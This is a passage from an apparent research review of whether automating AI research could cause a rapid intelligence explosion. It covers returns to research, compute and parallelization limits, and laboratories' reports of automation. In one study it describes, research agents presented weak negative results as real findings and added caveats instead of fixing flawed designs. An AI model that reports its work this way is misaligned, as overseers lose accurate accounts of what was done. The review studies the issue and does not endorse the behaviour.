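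Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* without relying on papers, using OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute from late 2022 onwards. Their growth rates work out to about 2.3-fold a year for staff, 3.7-fold for compute and 3-fold for the training efficiency of language models. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, partly because OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. With these weights, combined research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than software improved, so *r* is about 0.96.

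One method therefore puts *r* for language models well above 1, and the other puts it just below 1. Limits on compute could reduce *r* further. Ho and Whitfill found that, in one version of the model, holding experimental compute fixed would cut all their estimates to a third of their original values, putting them all below 1.

### From *r* to a timetable

Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would accelerate if the estimates based on papers were right and nothing else slowed it. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates of how quickly better software alone doubles training efficiency.

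| Doubling | Time it takes (months) | Total time so far (months) | Pace afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. But the acceleration is gradual at first. Software quality doubles fewer than four times in the first year, compared with about 2.7 times at today's pace. A laboratory that had just automated its research might therefore be unsure for most of a year whether progress was accelerating.

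The result is very sensitive to *r*. Nine doublings, which multiply software quality by 512, take 17 months in this calculation. They would take just over 40 months if *r* were exactly 1, and about nine years if *r* were 0.7 (with β = 1 and λ = 0.7). The widest of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals contains all three values of *r*, so for at least one field the estimates are compatible with both rapid acceleration and a long slowdown.

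The λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although crowding should make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such estimates unrealistic and explain that there isn't enough data to estimate the two exponents separately. They hope the ratio is more reliable. But the timetable depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If both exponents were half as large, *r* would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last, and reaching ten times the original pace would take about 32 months.

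The calculation might underestimate the speed of progress because it starts from today's pace, and a laboratory that had just gained millions of automated researchers would probably already be moving faster. If the first doubling took half as long as calculated, each later doubling would too.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, allows for this initial speed-up and treats it as uncertain, along with *r* and how much software can still improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. By a year of AI progress, they mean the recent annual gain from better software and more compute combined.

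Chan and colleagues' timetable is close to the first of these marks. Its last 12 months contain nearly eight doublings, which would take almost three years at today's rate of software progress. If software had no limit, the same formula would fit ten years' worth into the 12 months ending less than two months later. Whether an explosion compresses three years of progress or ten into one year therefore depends heavily on how much better software can get, which nobody knows. The two forecasts are not fully independent, because Davidson is one of Chan's co-authors.

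### Why the estimates may mislead

Laboratories' compute grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover, and some of the progress researchers attribute to better software may have depended on that growth. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which improves large training runs much more than small ones. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, compute would stay roughly constant, so improvements of this kind would be worth less and *r* would be lower than the historical data suggest.

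Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort. A count of language-model papers leaves out useful work in other fields. The transformer, for example, uses "residual connections", an idea that owes much to computer vision. But including every computer-vision paper would add much work unrelated to language. Chan and colleagues, who describe the measure as the number of unique authors, point out that such errors could bias *r* in either direction.

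The estimate based on OpenAI's staff and compute has the opposite gap, because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI learns from. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies. Including them would make total research inputs grow more slowly for the same amount of progress, which would raise the estimate of *r*.

Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they could not tell whether progress had sped up or slowed down. They suggest that it may have accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Most estimates also measure only the main stage of training. Chan and colleagues note that these estimates leave out later training and better scaffolds, so *r* could be higher.

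A more basic problem, Ord points out, is that when *A* measures efficiency, the model describes a labour explosion, in which AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

The estimates of *r* are harder to interpret because they use the efficiency of training, while the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently it runs a finished model. More efficient training lets a laboratory build a more capable AI with the same compute, and the standard model assumes that this is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues call that assumption potentially questionable.

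The error could be in either direction. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, gains in intelligence are worth more than the model assumes. Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more useful. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, and using it to measure software quality would lower *r*.

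The shape of the growth curve also depends on the scale used to measure progress, as Chalmers conceded about his own argument. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which researchers usually use to rate them. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, where strength determines the odds of winning. Ord explains that the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds.

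Finally, the model may not work at the speed of an intelligence explosion. Economists have tested it on economies whose research inputs and productivity grew by a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion would multiply the inputs many times over within a few years. The model also has no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel. In the model, infinitely many brilliant researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, but real researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version that avoids this result, but Ho and Whitfill say it is harder to estimate.

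Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the historical data would add little, and they recommend experiments instead. For example, a laboratory could give groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improved the software.

### Growth that beats every exponential but never reaches infinity

If each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. On a graph, software quality rises towards a vertical line, or asymptote, at that date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord is not sure anyone in the field expects a real system to get there, since progress would run into some limit first. But such a curve may fit part of the process well.

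Ord asks whether every process that outgrows all exponentials must reach infinity at a finite date. In the standard model, every such process does. With full automation, the speed of progress is proportional to *A*^*p*, where *p* = 1 + λ − β. (Ord calls this exponent *r*, but it is different from the ratio λ/β. The two are almost equal in Chan and colleagues' calculation only because β happens to be close to 1.) Software quality grows exponentially if *p* is 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date if *p* is even slightly above 1.

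The standard model gives this answer because it considers only powers of *A*. Ord's main counterexample is

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*.

Here the percentage growth rate is log *A*, which increases by the same amount each time *A* doubles. If *A* starts at 2, the growth rate is twice as high when *A* reaches 4, three times as high at 8 and four times as high at 16. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last, roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These fractions shrink towards zero, so growth eventually outpaces any exponential. But their sum has no upper limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long.

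If *f*(*A*) is the speed of progress at level *A*, a small rise d*A* takes time d*A*/*f*(*A*). The total time needed to pass through every level is therefore the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) up to infinity, and growth has a vertical asymptote exactly when this integral is finite. The integral is finite if *f*(*A*) is *A*^1.39 or *A*(log *A*)^2, but not if it is *A* log *A*.

Knowing that a process has an asymptote doesn't help much in predicting which process is faster before that point. The table compares Chan and colleagues' calculation with Ord's counterexample, which starts from *A* = 2 and is scaled so that its first doubling also takes 4.5 months.

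| Months | Doublings so far, speed proportional to *A*^1.39 | Doublings so far, speed proportional to *A* log *A* |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 13.5 | 4.6 | 7 |
| 18 | 10.9 | 15 |
| 22.5 | (infinite at about 19 months) | 31 |

In this example, the process without an asymptote stays ahead until about a week before the other reaches infinity. People living through either process would have equally little time to respond.

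Ord thinks growth of this kind is plausible if the number of AI researchers is proportional to *A* and each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they can use one another's results. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, had earlier preferred the same formula because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord accepts that the formula describes a narrow case, since even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find could rule it out. But he argues that once the model includes generation time, super-exponential progress normally has no asymptote, because an asymptote requires that time to shrink towards zero.

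Rising growth rates would therefore not be evidence of an approaching asymptote. Ord gives the example of an intelligence measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would outgrow every exponential but would still be finite on any date. Measurements over a limited period also cannot show whether an acceleration will last, because that depends on how progress responds at levels of *A* that nobody has yet reached. An *r* of 1.5 today could fall below 1 after a few more doublings, and Chan and colleagues note that it must eventually, as AI approaches computational and physical limits.

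AI could cause trouble even if its progress did not keep accelerating. Ord points out that if automation made research ten times as fast and the pace never increased again, AI would still advance as much each year as it would in a decade of human-only research.

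## What could slow or stop the feedback?

The calculations of *r* treat research labour as the only scarce input. A real laboratory also has to run experiments on a limited stock of chips, wait for training runs to finish, coordinate its researchers and find data. Any of these could slow a laboratory that had automated all its research, even if nobody chose to pause.

### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of compute?

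If a laboratory suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but no new chips, it could learn more from the same compute by designing each experiment more carefully or trying ideas on small models first. Labour and compute are substitutes if researchers can keep doing this, but complements if every good idea eventually needs a large test, because the wait for chips then soon limits progress.

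Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In the usual formula, research effort is

*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

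where *K* is research compute, *L* is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows how much research effort grows when only the number of researchers grows and the two inputs have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the effort | 266 times | about 250,000 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
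| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a fully automated laboratory with fixed compute. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires only that *r* exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI. If σ is exactly 1, *r* must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 3 when γ, the weight of compute, is two thirds.

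They then estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one laboratory (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and the laboratories used far more compute per employee. This response implies a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

Their second calculation counts experiments instead of raw compute. A frontier model is one of the most advanced of its time, and each generation has needed much more training compute than the last. If frontier models need ten times as much compute, a laboratory with ten times as much research compute can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. By this measure, the price of what the laboratories were buying rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically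 indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the laboratory can also run more near-frontier experiments.

The same 27 observations imply either that millions of AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on today's chips, or that most of them would be waiting for experiments. We have no good way to choose between these results, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that every laboratory in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. The second calculation uses the ratio of research compute to training compute to measure the number of experiments, so their assumption makes that number constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason.

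The first calculation uses better data, but it also has problems. If it were correct, adding training compute as a control should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. Calculating compute prices differently also lowers the first estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar, although it is just below 1 rather than above it.

People who doubt that compute would be a bottleneck mostly point to small experiments. If results from models a thousandth the size of frontier models reliably hold for the larger ones, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many useful tests. But this is a one-time gain, and to escape the limit altogether, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small models,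 and that more research could plausibly improve them. They add that some progress may not need experiments at all. More efficient training does not solve the problem by itself, because it stretches the compute for experiments and for frontier models by the same factor.

### Improvements that work best at large scale

Small experiments are a better guide if an improvement is worth as much in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training older and newer kinds of language model with different amounts of compute. An LSTM, an earlier design that reads text one step at a time, needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. But later refinements to the transformer gave about the same proportional gain at every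 scale.

Gundlach and colleagues combined their experiments with published estimates to account for a 6,930-fold rise in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly 13 doublings, and close to 90% of them came from improvements whose value depends on scale. Much of the apparent progress in software therefore depended on the growth of compute.

According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations per training run, a tiny amount by current standards, training efficiency would have risen 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold. Each doubling would have taken about 13 months instead of 7. Estimates of *r* divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort, so halving the growth rate of software quality halves *r*. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models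 would drop from 1.9 to about 1.

This correction is probably too harsh. An intelligence explosion would start with today's chips, and a laboratory with a large, fixed stock of compute could still benefit from a new design that works best at that scale. Such a design would be hard to find because small tests would understate its value, but the transformer's eightfold advantage over the LSTM would have been hard to miss even in a small test.

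### Is there enough compute to run the researchers?

A laboratory also needs compute to run its AI researchers, and Tadepalli focuses on this use. In his model, an acceleration can be sustained only if AI becomes more efficient and learns new research tasks quickly enough. He used data on recent progress to test whether AI is meeting both conditions.

For efficiency gains to keep the feedback from slowing, the output AI produces with a given amount of compute must at least double each time total research doubles. This is the condition that *r* be above 1, applied to the efficiency of running AI instead of training it. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research raises this efficiency about 2.1-fold, a return of 1.07.

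He measured capability by METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI completes half the time. He used its growth and the spread of lengths among 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how fast the share of research that only people can do is shrinking. He estimated that each doubling of the time horizon removes about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The return on capability is 3.45, well above 1, so efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck.

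Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The biggest unknown is how fast efficiency is improving, and his sources differ on this more than tenfold. The price of running openly available models suggests a 3.2-fold gain each year after allowing for better hardware. Counting only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale gives about 9% a year, and at that rate the return on efficiency would be about 0.1.

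Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments. A laboratory could meet both of his conditions and still stall because it lacked the compute to test its ideas.

### How long does each generation take?

Each round of feedback takes time, even when no resource is scarce. Ord compares it to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume rises once per tenth of a second. With AI, each round might take months or years.

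The length of a step is the generation time, which is easy to confuse with the doubling time. Suppose a laboratory produces a new AI model every six months, so the generation time is six months. If each model is twice as good as the last, the doubling time is also six months, but if each is eight times as good, the doubling time is two months. The standard model treats improvement as continuous, so it has no generation time.

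Ord proves that when improvement comes in steps, it can reach infinity by a finite date only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time and the sum of their improvements has no upper limit. Larger improvements cannot make up for too few generations. If a laboratory completes 20 generations before a given date and each adds a finite amount, the total is finite, however large.

For example, in Chan and colleagues' figures, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. If each generation brings exactly one doubling, infinitely many generations fit into 4.5/(1 − 0.76) = 18.75 months.

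Now suppose that no generation can take less than a month. The first six are unaffected and take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1 months, or about 15 months in total. The seventh would have taken 0.87 months but now takes one month, as does every later generation. By 18.75 months the laboratory has completed nine generations instead of infinitely many, and the growth curve no longer has a vertical asymptote.

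Even so, software quality in this example now doubles every month, which is 4.5 times the original pace. At that rate, it increases 4,096-fold in a year. If each generation also brought a larger improvement than the last, growth would still outpace every exponential. A floor on generation time is therefore a good argument against infinite growth but a much weaker one against a hard takeoff.

Ord thinks a minimum generation length is particularly likely, and describes how an explosion might then unfold. At first, human researchers set the pace. As AI takes over their work, each generation gets shorter and the growth rate rises. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress continues at a fast but steady exponential rate until it flattens out near some ceiling. That ceiling might be well below what physics allows, because even the best possible neural network may be much less intelligent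 than some other kind of AI that uses the same compute.

### Training runs and ways round them

At present the main training run is probably the slowest part of a generation. A three-month run allows at most four generations a year. At today's pace, software quality improves about 1.6-fold in three months. For progress to be ten times as fast, each three-month generation would have to improve it about 100-fold.

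A laboratory can avoid some of this wait by taking an existing model and repeating only post-training, the stages that follow the main training run. Rewriting the scaffold is even faster. Ord counts it among the shortest loops, which take seconds, but he expects loops this short to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

More efficient training can also save time. If a model needs a tenth of the compute, a three-month run takes about nine days on the same chips. The laboratory can either train an equally good model sooner or use the full three months to train a better one, which doesn't shorten the generation. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far post-training and efficiency gains can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

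### How many researchers can work at once?

Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes an alternative to the standard model that limits how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need to try one round of improvements before they could plan the next. AI experiments also contain steps that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but each one takes as long as before.

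Coordination is another difficulty. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine their discoveries. Discoveries that seem useful on their own may also overlap. Forethought describes a set of changes to the original transformer that would have made training 3.5 times as efficient if their separate gains had multiplied, but together they made it only 1.3 times as efficient.

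The outcome in Trammell's model depends on how quickly laboratories improve their "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing up research and combining the results. Suppose each doubling of software quality doubles the number of AI researchers but makes ideas 41% harder to find. If a laboratory's tools let it use all the new researchers, each doubling raises the growth rate by 41%. If it can use only 60% more researchers, the growth rate rises by 13%. If it can use only 41% more, the growth rate stays constant and there is no explosion.

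Trammell also gives good reasons to think the limit may be loose. AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment records without years of training. He thinks switching from human to AI researchers could therefore bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. Each AI might also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding researchers. However, copies of one model currently share the same biases, and he remarks that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

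Nobody has measured how many AI researchers a laboratory could use. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find the point where extra agents mostly duplicate work.

### Data and tasks that AI cannot do

Laboratories have trained language models largely on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues say that the supply of this text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI systems that surpass them. In mathematics and programming, developers have avoided this problem by having models make many attempts and learn from the successful ones. This method suits AI R&D, where feedback is quick, better than fields such as biology, so a shortage of data is more likely to make a takeoff uneven than to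 prevent one.

Research tasks that AI cannot do are weak links too. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones models AI's effect on a field of research as depending on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can overcome these bottlenecks. Tadepalli's estimate for capability also supports the case for an explosion. But as he points out, nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, and the ones METR can time may well be easier to automate than choosing what to study next.

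### Which limits could prevent a fast takeoff?

The table ranks the limits by the quality of the evidence that they would matter, starting with the best.

| Limit | Evidence | Likely effect if it is severe |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements depend on scale | Controlled training experiments, extrapolated to larger models | Lowers *r*, perhaps below 1 |
| Long training runs | Known run lengths and a mathematical proof, but nothing on how short generations could become | Delay |
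| Too little compute for experiments | 27 rough observations with contradictory results | No lasting acceleration without more chips |
| AI too expensive to run | Several estimates that differ more than tenfold | No lasting acceleration without more chips |
| Shortage of data | A forecast for internet text, but little evidence about AI R&D | An uneven takeoff |
| Tasks AI cannot do | Theory and one indirect estimate | Delay until AI learns them, or no acceleration if it learns too slowly |
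| Limits on parallel work | Theory alone | A slower explosion, or none |

Compute is the most serious of these limits for anyone who expects a hard takeoff. If useful experiments have to grow with frontier models, progress can speed up only as laboratories obtain more chips. Making chips and building data centres takes years, so the takeoff would be gradual even with millions of automated researchers. There is only weak evidence either way on whether experiments have to grow like this.

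Long training runs would mostly slow the feedback. If every generation in the earlier example took at least three months, the first ten would take about 32 months instead of 17 or 18. That is long enough to count as a gradual takeoff by the usual definition, although a government that needed three years to pass a law would still be too late.

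## How much of their own research have AI laboratories automated?

By September 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and running many of their experiments. People still chose what to research and judged the results. Almost all the figures come from the laboratories, which have the only detailed records but also have an interest in how capable their systems appear.

### What the laboratories report

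Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

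Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, in which the model must speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while the code still passes fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. According to Anthropic, a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

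In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as programming. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says the index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. Level 0 means no AI involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it would find a problem, choose a response, and develop, test and deploy a solution without help. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, and none reached level 5.

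Anthropic used Claude to produce these ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. If that model tends to overrate Claude's contribution, the index is too high. The levels also make change look abrupt, because a modest improvement in Claude could move many tasks from level 3 to level 4 at once. So the rise from 1% to 26% does not mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much.

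OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On September 6, the company said that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a job a person could do in one adds a full day to the count.

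OpenAI's agents also needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They also quote Google as saying that its staff use AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". That is too vague to compare Google with the other two companies.

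### Code, completed tasks and faster progress

A laboratory's code output can grow far more than the number of useful tasks it completes, and that number can grow far more than the pace at which its AI improves. Anthropic has published figures for several of these measures.

| What Anthropic measured | Gain | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small model's training code after Claude rewrote it | 52 times | April 2026 |
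| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 8 times | April to June 2026 |
| Research staff's estimate of their own output, relative to having no AI | 4 times | March 2026 |
| Speed of AI research, relative to having no AI assistance | Less than 2 times | August 2026 |

The gains are smaller on measures closer to AI progress. The 52-fold speed-up came from a test that starts with code that has a lot of room for improvement. A laboratory's main training code has much less, because engineers have spent years improving it. By comparison, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel in Gemini's training by only 23%.

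Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Some of the additional code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make these fixes, which were useful but did not bring the next model forward by four years.

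The fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 research staff, who estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, notes the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. The developers in METR's 2025 trial, for instance, thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. In a METR survey of technical workers that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

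The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This is the most relevant of the four figures, though it is still the company's own judgement. Anthropic's incentives are also different here, because a modest speedup makes a risk report more reassuring.

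Weak links could explain why research is not moving twice as fast even though staff produce four times as much. Faster coding does not shorten the wait for experiments, and people can become a bottleneck too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now generates so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint.

OpenAI is similarly cautious about its own figures and says that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as they have. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025, so its researchers might have run more experiments even without better agents.

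### Agents do best when they have a score to improve

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of Claude agents investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

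Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and separate credits for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the result. Their own papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer.

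The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had understood the questions and proposed approaches much like the researchers' own. They then dismissed these ideas after testing them on small datasets, some of them artificial, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with hours to spare, having spent less than half of their model budget. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the work.

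The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, are known for arguing that AI will change the economy slowly. But bias probably does not explain the rejections, because the agents' automated reviewers never accepted the papers either, over dozens of rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own scaffold and found nearly all the same failures, though newer models may do better.

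An AI-written paper has passed blind peer review at a conference workshop, but it was one of three that its developers had entered, and a developer could submit many more and report only the successes. Peer review is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the conference repeated the process.

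Anthropic reports much better results on "open-ended" work. Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to a Claude model that judged the sessions. But a problem can be open-ended in this sense and still have an obvious test of success. In one example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours, which would have taken a person two to three days. Claude's success was clear because the fix worked, whereas the agents writing conference papers had to judge for themselves whether they had answered the question.

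Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's research judgement is also improving. It collected 129 moments from real sessions at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A Claude model that knew how each session had ended then compared the models' suggestions with the researchers'. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative.

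Anthropic argues that weak judgement may not hold AI back much, because brilliant new ideas are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a reasonable description of a laboratory's daily work. But incremental research also needs fairly ordinary kinds of judgement, such as noticing that an approach is not working or that there is time to try another, and the agents in the conference-paper test failed at these.

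### What METR's time horizons can and cannot measure

METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, is the best-known outside measure of how long a task AI can handle. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours two years later. Anthropic says the horizon now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. It describes these as tasks that AI can "reliably" complete, but few employers would consider a 50% success rate reliable.

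METR's tasks are too short to measure the newest models' horizons precisely. METR found that Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks long enough that the model fails about half of them. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks available, METR cannot tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. The measure became much less useful just as laboratories began to hand over large parts of their research to AI.

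The shorter doubling time shows that AI has been improving faster, but it doesn't identify the cause, because laboratories have also used much more compute and hired more staff. The acceleration would be self-sustaining only if progress sped up without this growth in outside inputs.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated whether AI contributes enough to research to make acceleration self-sustaining. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates both each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

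The calculation estimates *r* and the two numbers that they multiply it by. Progress can keep accelerating by itself only if the product is above 1:

1. **Returns to research (*r*).** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and compute that go into research, so *r* is about 1.
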